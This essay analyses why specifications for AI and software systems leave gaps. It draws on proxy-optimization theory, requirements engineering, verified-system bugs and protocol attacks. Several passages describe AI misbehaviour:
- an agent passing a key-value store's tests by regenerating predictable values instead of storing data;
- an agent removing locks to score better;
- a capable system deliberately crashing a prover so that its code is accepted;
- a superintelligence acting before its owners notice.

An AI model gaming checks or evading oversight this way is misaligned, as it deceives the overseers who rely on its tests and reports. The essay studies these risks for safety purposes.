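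In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These were formal specifications written by professionals, yet a vacuous pass meant much less than it seemed to. In the researchers' experience, it always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's work on hardware, so it may not apply to other fields, and it counts engineers' mistakes rather than loopholes found by a machine.

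An engineer can detect this kind of pass by replacing the then-part of the formula with something that is always false and running the checker again. If G(Request → false) also passes, then no request ever arrives. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, defines a vacuous pass more generally as one in which some part of the formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it.

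Commercial model checkers now run this test routinely, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but no equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that people apply to the work of AI agents. The test would catch a machine that cut the telephone line, but even in a model checker it would miss one that let through a single order, filled it properly and then cut the line.

### When the objective leaves something out

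The specifications so far have been sentences that a system either satisfies or does not. Many AI systems instead maximize a numerical objective, and there is a theorem about the harm that omissions from such an objective can cause.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L numerical attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

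The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

A case with two attributes shows what can happen. Let p measure the supply of paperclips and w the supply of clean water, with p + w ≤ 6 and

U = −32 × (2⁻ᵖ + 2⁻ʷ)

Each unit of water lost doubles the harm from the water shortage, and each unit gained halves it. The same is true of paperclips. Zero has no special meaning on either scale, so negative values are possible. The robot turns water into paperclips, and its proxy measures only paperclips (p).

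| Paperclips, p | Clean water, w | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −17 |
| 3 | 3 | −8 |
| 5 | 1 | −17 |
| 6 | 0 | −32.5 |
| 8 | −2 | −128.1 |
| 10 | −4 | −512.0 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. Utility also rises until there are three units of each, then falls until the water reaches its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under quite general conditions. Take any level of utility u, however low, and any attribute that the proxy omits. If that attribute can fall low enough, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the person with a utility of u or less. The proof requires that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. They also prove the converse, that if this condition fails, the guarantee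 fails for at least one proxy.

The example illustrates the main step of the proof. The set of possible states with a utility of at least −17 is compact, so one of them has the most paperclips, namely p = 5 and w = 1. If the water can fall further, the robot can give up a little more of it to make a few more paperclips. The highest value of the proxy therefore lies outside the set, and a robot that keeps approaching that value has to leave the set.

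### Which conditions can be doubted?

Compactness fails if paperclips can always make up for lost water. With U = p + w, for example, utility would stay at 6 however much water the robot converted. Such a tradeoff seems unrealistic for things people need to live, but it may be reasonable for minor conveniences.

The lower limit on w matters just as much. If w could not fall below 2, the robot would stop at p = 4 and w = 2. Utility would then be −10, which is higher than at the start, even though the proxy does not include water.

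The theorem also assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. In practice, some of these things support one another. A system that depends on human workers to run a paperclip factory has a reason to keep them healthy, even if its objective includes only paperclips. But this protection lasts only as long as the system needs the workers, and a superintelligence might not need them for long.

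Real systems also rarely optimize anything completely. A robot that happened to stop at p = 3 would have produced the best possible result, although nothing in its proxy would make it stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can prevent the loss by regularly revising the proxy if, among other things, the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't hinder the revisions.

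Finally, the robot cares about nothing except the proxy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI agent values both its firm's expected profit and its score on an unauthorized task. The agent diverts capacity to the task only until the profit lost from diverting another unit outweighs the gain in its score. Such an agent can stop well short of the extreme, but only if someone has given it a concern for the firm's real profit. A robot whose objective omits water has no similar concern for water to limit what it does.

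### Why capability matters

A specification permits many behaviours, but a system can exhibit only those it can find and carry out. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a gap in an objective, and these plans score higher than all the others. A system that picks the highest-scoring of a thousand random plans will pick one of these about once in a thousand attempts. With the same objective, a system that picks from ten million random plans will almost always pick one.

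Physical power has a similar effect because it removes the limits that make omissions from a specification harmless in an ordinary factory machine. It also makes the theorem's conditions more realistic, since a superintelligence could optimize more thoroughly and push the things people value closer to their minimum levels.

A system does not need general intelligence to find a loophole. Slugs found one because it could search the maze exhaustively, and the smallest maze had only six cells. The real world is far too large for even a superintelligence to examine every possible plan, but a superintelligence could examine many that no engineer had considered.

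A stronger search also finds better ways of doing what people want. In the water example, the first two units of paperclips were a real improvement. If no loophole scores higher than honest work, a more capable system may simply do better work. But Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong optimization turns a gap between objective and intent into serious harm, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which this happens. They report no experiments, and their conclusion rests partly on the fact that nobody has shown that the gaps in real systems are of a harmless kind. Their argument is a reason for caution, but not evidence that any particular system is close to that point.

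The two-attribute example supports a narrower version of their claim. Utility starts to fall when p passes 3, but this threshold depends on how much people need water, which the proxy does not include. Someone who watched only the supply of paperclips would see steady progress from the first row of the table to the last.

Testing a weaker system first gives only limited reassurance. If the engineer tests her specification on a simple planner, she learns which gaps that planner can find. A much stronger planner given the same specification may find gaps that her tests could not have revealed.

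## Why has requirements engineering found no way to complete a specification?

If tests cannot reveal every gap in a specification, an engineer might try to write one that has no gaps. Requirements engineers have worked on this for decades, and they can already prove that some specifications are complete in a limited sense. The word "complete" has at least three meanings here:

- A specification is internally complete if it gives a response to every input it mentions, in every situation it describes.
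- It is complete relative to stated goals if it and the domain assumptions together entail every goal that people have written down.
- It is externally complete if it omits nothing that the intent demands.

Kaindl and Ferdigg are concerned with external completeness, which is whether a specification captures all of the intent behind it. A computer can check a specification for internal completeness or against stated goals because everything it has to compare is in writing. Nobody has a complete written statement of the intent, so a computer cannot check external completeness this way.

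### A response to every input

Suppose the specification for a paperclip machine has two rules. If the stock covers an order, the machine ships the paperclips. If the stock does not cover the order and there is wire, it makes more. Let A mean "the stock covers the order" and B mean "there is wire". The rules apply when

A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

This expression is false if A and B are both false, so the specification has no response for a day when both paperclips and wire run out. If the engineer adds a third rule for ¬A ∧ ¬B, such as "tell the customer", the expression becomes a tautology, meaning it is true whatever the values of A and B.

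Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson developed checks of this kind in the 1990s for specifications written as state machines. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report, explains that the analysis reduces to deciding whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies. The analysis covers both single inputs and sequences of inputs, and also checks for conflicting requirements. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a similar technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory that automatically detects missing cases and circular definitions in specifications written as tables.

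These checks are useful because people easily overlook combinations of conditions. But the three rules for the paperclip machine pass them without covering a customer who cancels an order, because neither A nor B mentions cancelling. If the engineer adds cancellation as an input, the rules will need to include a response to it in every situation to pass, but any response she writes will do, even a bad one.

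### Goals and the obstacles to them

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from goals instead of inputs. On the definition they use, a specification is complete if it meets all the stated goals. They observe that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal, because people imagine that everyone and everything will behave as expected. Their method looks for obstacles, in a technical sense of the word. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if it is consistent with the domain assumptions E and

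E, O ⊢ ¬G

An engineer can find obstacles by negating the goal and working backwards through the domain assumptions to see what would bring the failure about. A set of obstacles O₁, ..., Oₙ is domain-complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

E, ¬O₁, ..., ¬Oₙ ⊢ G

In their example, a simplified version of the Warsaw problem, the software enables reverse thrust whenever the wheels are turning. The designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Three known facts suggest obstacles to this assumption: wheels turn only if they are lowered, only if nothing blocks them, and only if the aircraft is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water).

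The set of three obstacles is domain-complete only if E includes a further statement, that the wheels of a moving aircraft turn if they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. The proof would still go through even if this statement were false. Proving domain-completeness therefore shows that we have thought of every obstacle only if E describes the runway correctly.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on London's ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. One goal was that within 3 minutes of every call, orders should reach an ambulance able to get to the scene within 11 minutes. The obstacles they derived included a crew getting lost in unfamiliar territory, ignoring its orders, or taking orders meant for another ambulance. These obstacles covered the problems that had occurred in the two failures and many others that could have occurred. This is encouraging,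 but accounts of the failures were already public, so the exercise does not show that engineers would have found the same obstacles beforehand.

Designers also have to resolve the obstacles they find. To deal with crews who take the wrong orders, they could stop an ambulance from leaving the station until its own terminal has received an order, or have the crew report the switch by radio. Either remedy adds a goal, which may have its own obstacles or interfere with other goals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest stopping when the remaining obstacles are acceptable, which requires a judgement about risk and cost.

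A later tool automates much of the search for obstacles. In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012) use a model checker to produce one run of the system that violates a goal and another that satisfies it. A learning program then proposes obstacles that are present in the first run and absent from the second. An engineer picks the likely and serious obstacles, adds any facts about the domain that these bring to mind, and starts the next round. The process ends when the set of obstacles is domain-complete.

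In an example from Alrajeh and colleagues, a train must stop when the signal is set to stop. Given that a train stops only if the driver responds and the signal is visible, the tool finds two obstacles: the driver doesn't respond, or the signal isn't visible. To establish that this list is complete, the tool would also need a fact that guarantees stopping, such as "a train stops if the driver sees the signal and responds". An engineer who had forgotten about brake failure might well supply this. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is "bounded by what we know about the domain".

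With machine learning, engineers can also look for obstacles by experiment. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, generated scenarios for a simulated car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. This revealed an unstated assumption that pedestrians would look large enough in the camera image. A larger network was more accurate but took 28 per cent longer to process each image, so the car braked too late at short distances. In normal weather, training the original network on 1,000 more examples of children reduced the collision rate in the previously failed scenarios from 100 per cent to zero.

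Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete or that repeated repairs will eventually stop producing new failures. Their experiments used two types of pedestrian, adults and children, so they could not have shown how the car treats somebody in a wheelchair. The scenarios could include wheelchairs, but somebody would have to think of adding them.

### Wants that nobody has written down

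In requirements engineering, "validation" means checking a specification against what people really want. Cheng and Atlee (2007), in *Research Directions in Requirements Engineering*, describe it as normally a subjective evaluation against informal or undocumented requirements. These people usually have to review the specification themselves. Animations and simulations help them see what it would permit, but they can object only to what they notice.

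One reason for omissions is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it or without thinking it needs stating. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The test values came from a predictable sequence, so the agent's program kept only the number needed to restart the sequence and regenerated each value when the test requested it. The program passed every correctness test and handled about six times as many requests. The requirements did not mention that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to write this down, and admit that they had not.

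People sometimes can't specify what they want in advance because they don't form the preference until they see the system at work. Krentsel and colleagues describe a manager who lets an AI agent handle refunds and doesn't realize that a person should approve large ones until the agent pays out its first four-figure sum. An interviewer could have asked about large refunds in advance, but the manager might have given a different answer before seeing one.

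A specification can also become incomplete after people finish it. A program that runs correctly may crash when an update to other software leaves it with less memory. New laws can add requirements, and, as Jackson warned, the system itself may change how people behave. Cheng and Atlee note that a system's environment is often its least understood and most uncertain aspect. A superintelligence that develops new technology could change the world faster than people could revise their description of it.

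### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Early AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to describe simple actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified it in 1969 as the frame problem. Suppose a robot moves a box of paperclips from a table to a shelf. A logical description of the action has to imply that the box is now on the shelf, and that the box is still the same colour, the lamp is still on and the door is still closed. A statement about where the box is implies only the first of these. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, an engineer might need close to 100,000 statements about what does not change.

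Logicians later found much shorter descriptions. For example, the lamp is on after an action if and only if the action switched it on, or it was already on and the action did not switch it off. One such sentence for each fact replaces all the statements about irrelevant actions. But whoever writes the sentence must list every action that can put the lamp out. If the list leaves out cutting the power cable, and a robot can do that, the sentence is false.

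Someone could describe perfectly what a plan would change and still not know which of those changes people would mind. A robot that correctly predicts that its plan will cut off a neighbour's electricity has solved the frame problem for that plan, but the prediction alone is not a reason for it to choose a different plan.

McCarthy's qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs to succeed. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined somebody proposing to walk to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle does not say that there is no bridge. The same person might object that the boat could have a leak or no oars. Someone could reword the puzzle to rule out bridges, leaks and missing oars, but there would always be something else to rule out, such as a helicopter.

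McCarthy's solution was to reason as if the known exceptions were the only ones until another comes up. A machine that reasons this way concludes that the boat will work, then withdraws the conclusion if somebody mentions a leak. Sensible people read puzzles the same way. The method lets a machine plan without an endless list of conditions, but it does not make the list complete. The statement that an aircraft's wheels turn if they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning may also be missing an exception, and learning of it during a landing may be too late.

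### Incomplete contracts

Economists have a similar theory about contracts, which cannot specify what to do in every event that might matter. Suppose a paperclip factory and a steel mill sign a ten-year contract that fixes the price and grade of wire. Three years later, the government bans a chemical that the mill uses to make that grade. The contract does not cover this, so somebody has to decide whether to supply another grade, rebuild the mill or stop.

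The economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. In the theory he developed with his co-authors, the owner of an asset may decide anything about its use that the contract leaves open. If the factory's owners expect to suffer from decisions made at the mill, they can buy the mill. People can therefore choose who will fill the gaps in a contract without knowing what the gaps are.

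A gap in a specification, like a gap in a contract, leaves a decision to somebody. With ordinary software, the owners can usually change the program when an unforeseen case arises. A superintelligence might act before its owners noticed, so it would make the decision in practice even if they legally owned the system. Firms also have courts to interpret their contracts, and they often want to do business with each other again. Neither the courts nor the prospect of future business would restrain a system that no court could compel and that did not need its owners.

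### Two gaps that nobody can certify as closed

Krentsel and colleagues combine several of these ideas into a general argument about software written by AI agents. In their terms, the requirement gap, which affects R in Jackson's formula, is the difference between what people intend and the requirements they record. The model gap, which affects E, is the difference between the real world and the description of it that engineers use when they check a program. A program can also have an evaluation gap, where it passes its tests but violates the recorded requirements in a situation the tests missed, though a sound proof can close that gap.

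The key-value store had both a requirement gap and a model gap, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. For example, making the test values less predictable would still have left the requirements without the missing sentence.

Certifying that the requirement gap is closed would require showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways to do this. People could judge every possible run of the program in advance, but there are far too many runs, and describing each one fully would require a perfect model of the world. Or engineers could replace the people with a program that predicts their judgements. If the program learns from past judgements, it may match all of them and still be wrong about new cases, like the networks that learned to add digits they had misread. If engineers wrote its rules by hand, they would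 have to specify how people apply tacit knowledge and change their minds.

For a related reason, it is hard to certify that the model gap has been closed. Engineers cannot test a program in every real situation, because some are too dangerous to create and others have not arisen yet. They could prove that the program works in a formal description of the world, but that description is another model, and adding detail to it does not prove that it includes everything important.

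This argument is persuasive, but Krentsel and colleagues do not prove that no other way to certify a specification exists. The argument also concerns what people can know, so a specification might happen to contain everything the intent demands even though nobody could establish that it does.

Safety may also require less than they ask for. A specification can be safe even if it forbids a great deal of acceptable behaviour, as long as everything it permits is acceptable. An engineer could therefore permit only a few simple actions that people understand well. She would still have to show that each action is acceptable in every situation where the system might take it, so the model gap would remain.

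Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded tasks. An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256, so that 200 and 100 give 44. This formula gives the correct output for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If people want only correct outputs, both gaps can be closed. The exception doesn't extend to the adder's speed, power use or behavior when it overheats, which would need further requirements and a larger model.

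The gaps are narrower in some other domains. In formal mathematics, the relevant world is the formal system itself, so the model gap almost disappears, though somebody may still translate a conjecture into the wrong formula. Engineers who speed up an existing program can require the new version to behave like the old one, which already contains many decisions that nobody wrote down but may also contain old mistakes.

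As with the sorting program, a formula for the right output is enough only while the system does nothing else that people would mind.

### A claimed proof about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that it is mathematically impossible to specify harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(harm) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are whether a case is harmful before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(harm; specification) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

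I(harm; specification) < H(harm)

for any specification, provided that harm is defined outside it. The proof sketch has two steps. Because harm is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine harm completely and so lack nothing, which contradicts the first step.

The proof's first step is weak because a text can contain all the information about something outside it. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, two of them harmful. Our uncertainty about whether a case is harmful is 1 bit. A specification that labels all four correctly removes the whole bit, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the theorem is false. If the specification labels one of the harmful cases safe, it removes only about 0.31 bits, and the theorem is true. To prove the theorem in general, Young would have to show that nobody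 can write a correct specification. Calling harm "external" does not show this, because addition is also external to an adder's specification, and that specification captures it.

Young also proposes to measure how well a system is aligned by dividing the mutual information by the entropy. Like the axioms about paperclips, this measure does not distinguish correct labels from consistently reversed ones. A specification that labels every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful gets the highest possible score, 1, because anyone who knows the labels are reversed can recover the truth from them.

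The paper is more convincing on disagreement about the meaning of harm. In a medical emergency, doctors may have to choose between one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones. Some people would say the least harmful choice is to prevent the worst individual injury, and others would say it is to reduce the total harm. Young measures this spread of meanings with what the paper calls semantic entropy. If the spread is real, no single specification can match what everyone means by harm.

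Young offers the further claims about semantic entropy only as conjectures, and accepts that critics could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference. The paper advises building systems that recognize their own uncertainty and keep people in charge. This advice doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, because it would be sensible even if a complete specification of harm existed but nobody could confirm that they had found it.

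### Missing requirements in machine learning

Alrajeh and colleagues list missing requirements and assumptions among the major reported causes of software failure. In machine learning, omissions often arise when researchers turn a broad requirement such as fairness into a number they can measure. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured a property of this kind as well as performance on the main task.

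In 62 of the papers, researchers also tried to improve the measured property, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. But 59 gave no recommendation on how developers should use the measurements, and only one explained concretely how to use them to improve the system overall. Roth and colleagues selected highly cited research papers, so their figures do not show how often commercial projects make the same omission. They also note that the European Union's AI Act implicitly assumes that every requirement it imposes has an accurate measure. If a measure of fairness omits some kind of unfairness, a company could pass the test by making that kind worse.

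Language models make specifications more important in one respect, because they can quickly turn an incomplete specification into working software. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that people will depend more on good specifications as AI gets better at writing software. Experienced programmers often notice a missing requirement and ask about it. An AI system may instead build plausible software that omits the requirement, and write tests that omit it too.

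Sirqueira and Faciroli also write that language models do not infer an organization's implicit objectives. This is too strong as a general claim, and their article does not test it. The article cites an experiment on whether models could interpret regulatory requirements, in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41 per cent to 81 per cent when researchers supplied the surrounding paragraph instead of a single sentence. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiment did not ask it to find missing requirements. But the result suggests that a model can recover some of what one sentence omits if somebody has written it down elsewhere.

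According to Krentsel and colleagues, earlier research found that language models produce fewer bugs when they ask clarifying questions before writing code. A model can also invent cases in which two reasonable readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour, and ask people which they want. This could reveal many omissions that a tired engineer would miss.

Krentsel and colleagues expect better models to resolve common, well-documented omissions, leaving those that involve rare conditions or are specific to one organization. Each further omission may then take more work to find than the last. In one of their examples, a storage system has learned to delete files correctly, but it is unclear whether restoring an old backup should bring back files deleted since then. More examples of ordinary deletions would not settle this, because the people responsible for the system may not have decided.

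## What has gone wrong in systems that were proved correct?

An incomplete specification can still be valuable if engineers can prove that their system satisfies it. They have written such proofs for the core of an operating system, for a compiler and for software that runs on many machines at once, with a computer checking every step. Researchers later looked for errors in some of this software, and their results show where a system can fail despite a correct proof.

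### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Companies often keep copies of their data on several servers, so the service continues if one server crashes. The servers have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. The rules they follow are called distributed protocols, and they are very hard to implement correctly.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

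| Place | Bugs | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols | 0 | |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A false assumption about the network, the disk or memory |
| Specifications | 2 | A missing requirement, or a check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A report of success after the proof program had crashed |

Chapar had a sound proof but failed because one of its assumptions was false. Its servers were supposed to guarantee that anyone who could see a reply could also see the message it answered. The algorithm required a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a duplicate of an old update overwrote a newer one, and a user saw the reply without the message. In Jackson's terms, the domain assumption E was false, as it was at Warsaw.

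One bug in Verdi appeared in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. The proof did not cover memory use, and this code ran out of memory and crashed when a server tried to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. These are serious failures in systems meant to keep a service running, but neither Verdi's developers nor Chapar's had tried to prove that their servers would keep responding. They had specified which answers a server may give, and a crashed server doesn't violate that specification because it gives no answers.

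IronFleet's specification did not require servers to recognize duplicate requests. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server that carries out "pay £50" twice has made a mistake. IronFleet's servers did recognize duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood "linearizability", the technical name for the guarantee, not to include protection against duplicates. Both groups were experts, but they understood the word differently even with a formal specification.

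The other faulty specification was in a test program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that a user who saw the post "Uploaded" could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which it had already established, so the test passed whether or not the user could see the photo.

The worst bug in the tools was in IronFleet's build program, which read the verifier's output to check whether a proof had succeeded. It stopped reading at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. After a crash, it therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet had incompatible libraries and crashed on starting, which triggered this bug.

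### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search, looked specifically for errors in the protocols, and found none. They also studied a year of bug reports from four similar unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger, had many more users and offered features that the prototypes lacked. But the absence of protocol bugs in the prototypes is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

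Proving more of a system also seems to help. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code. For example, its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet. Verdi's developers had not, and oversized messages caused two of Verdi's bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues propose a way to find omissions like the one in IronFleet's specification. A tool disables parts of the program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes without a feature, the specification does not require it. This works only for features the programmers have already built, so it would not have found the omission if they had never thought of duplicate requests.

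### The dishonest participant

A proof can also leave out a kind of participant. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) described a protocol that lets two parties on a network, say Alice and Bob, verify each other's identity. Alice sends Bob a new random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob returns it with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and Alice sends Bob's number back. Each has then shown the other that they can read messages encrypted for them alone.

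Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could copy, alter and replay anything on the network. They admitted that this might seem extreme but thought it the only safe view. They also warned that protocols like theirs can easily contain "extremely subtle errors" that ordinary use would probably not reveal, and asked for techniques to verify such protocols.

Needham later helped to develop one. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) gave formal rules for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. For example, if Bob believes that only he and Alice know a certain number, and he receives an encrypted message containing it, he may conclude that the message came from Alice. When they applied the rules to the 1978 protocol, they found one weakness, that neither party could tell whether the other's public key was up to date. Otherwise they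 found that the protocol worked, leaving Alice and Bob with secret numbers they could use to identify themselves to each other.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that the protocol could fail even if the keys were up to date and nobody broke the encryption. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory can use her replies to impersonate Alice to Bob, even though Alice and Bob both follow the protocol correctly. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can then ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to Mallory's.

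The favourable analysis relied on the premise that only Alice and Bob knew Bob's random number. This is true if every user is honest, but it fails in Lowe's case because Alice passes the number to Mallory, believing that Mallory generated it. The 1978 protocol therefore depended on an unstated assumption that all attackers would be outsiders.

Lowe later called the 1989 analysis an incorrect proof, which is a little harsh, because Burrows and colleagues had written that they made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. Their conclusion therefore did not cover Mallory. In a 1999 talk, Needham (2000), in *Keynote Address*, recalled assuming that participants were honest and programs were correct, while the environment was "thoroughly wicked", and he remembered being quite explicit about this. The assumptions listed at the start of the 1978 paper describe the hostile environment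 but do not mention honesty.

A computer can find the fault once somebody includes a dishonest user in the model. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a model checker called FDR. His model contained Alice, Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages, and who was also an ordinary user whom others might contact. The requirement was that Bob should accept a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with him. FDR returned a sequence of eight events after which Bob could accept a session that Alice had never started. Lowe reports that tests like this typically took less than two minutes. The protocol had been public for 17 years before he published the attack.

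In the repaired protocol, Bob includes his own name in his encrypted reply. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she would reject the message when she saw Bob's name. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a network where Alice and Bob each take part in one session. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on this small one.

This time he listed the proof's assumptions, including that secret keys stay secret and that an intruder cannot alter an encrypted message before replaying it. He pointed out that one common encryption method can let an intruder split a message into usable parts, in which case the proof does not apply. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the repaired protocol is secure against arbitrary active attacks if it uses standard encryption methods that are themselves provably secure.

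### Can people check a formal specification by reading it?

Engineers usually rely on people to find mistakes in a specification. They hope careful readers can do this because a specification is often shorter and simpler than the program. Several experiments have tested how well people do it.

Ben Greenman and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, which uses G for "always" and F for "eventually". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), summarizing the study in *STL*, report that participants usually translated formulas into English well but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. Some misunderstood F, and others accidentally omitted or added an F or G. Such a mistake can completely change a specification. Without its G, the paperclip factory's rule G(Order → F Deliver) applies only to an order that arrives at the first moment.

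Siu and colleagues tested people on a harder task, judging whether a specification ensures the behaviour they want. The 62 participants were adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. They saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements, written in signal temporal logic, which can also express time limits and measured quantities. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether the specification allowed blue to lose or whether no plan could satisfy it.

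Each participant judged 30 cases, each presented as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree. On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only difficulty. Those who knew more about formal methods tended to do better, although their scores varied widely. The 13 who called themselves familiar with the subject were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

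The most worrying errors involved specifications that allowed blue to lose, which participants judged wrongly more often than correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification tells a robot to fetch the flag and bring it home but does not tell it to avoid the red players. A reader who imagines a sensible route will approve the specification, although it also permits a route straight into a red player.

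These results do not show how well professional engineers would do on a real project. Most participants had little training, the game was new to all of them, and they had less at stake than someone approving a real robot. On the other hand, the formulas had at most 49 symbols, and real specifications are usually much longer.

Earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues also describe, suggest another reason why readers miss omissions. Computer scientists trained in the specification language Z reasoned less formally when the formulas referred to real things, relying on what they knew about those things instead of on what was written. Someone who reads "Paperclip(x)" knows that paperclips hold paper, and may not notice that the axioms never mention it.

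Teaching may not solve the problem. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method. Their title, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that the outcome was discouraging.

A different approach is to ask people for easier judgements. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method in which a user looks at example runs of a robot and labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. The computer can start with millions of candidate formulas, and it discards every one that conflicts with a label. The user never has to read a formula or imagine every plan that it permits, but a label can reflect only what the user notices in the run.

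### Accidental faults and deliberate ones

A proof about a system holds however intelligent the system becomes, provided the proof's assumptions are true and the tools work. It covers every behaviour the assumptions allow, including behaviour no engineer has imagined. A superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a proved specification only through a false assumption, a faulty tool or something the specification left out. Verified systems built by people have failed in the same ways.

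These systems are much weaker evidence of how often a superintelligence would find such a fault. Three prototypes and one protocol are a small sample, and most of the faults were accidents. The programmers wanted their systems to work, and nobody was choosing code because the verifier would miss its faults.

Fonseca and colleagues partly attribute the most encouraging result, the lack of protocol bugs, to redundancy. A proved component can fail only if the code contains an error and the specification or the verifier has another error that hides it. Two independent mistakes rarely match like this. But a capable system that writes its own code could look for a gap in the specification first and then write code that exploits it. If it knew about the bug in IronFleet's build program, it could crash the prover on purpose and get any program accepted. Fonseca and colleagues remark that correct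 tools matter even more when the programmer is an adversary.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the two cases with an example about timing. Parts of a program that run at the same moment can interfere with each other, and programmers use locks to prevent this. Tests may fail to catch a missing lock through bad luck. But an AI agent told to make the program faster might remove the locks because the program then scores better, and pass because the tests never create the conditions in which the parts collide. The error could be the same in both programs, but in the second it exists because it made the program faster. A record made up mostly of accidents would therefore lead us to underestimate how often a system under pressure to score well exploits a gap.

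The people who write specifications can also use a powerful search. FDR found an attack that experts had overlooked for years, and a more capable system might find many more before anyone relies on the specification. But FDR's search included a dishonest user only because Lowe had described one.

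## Do present AI systems find the gaps in specifications?

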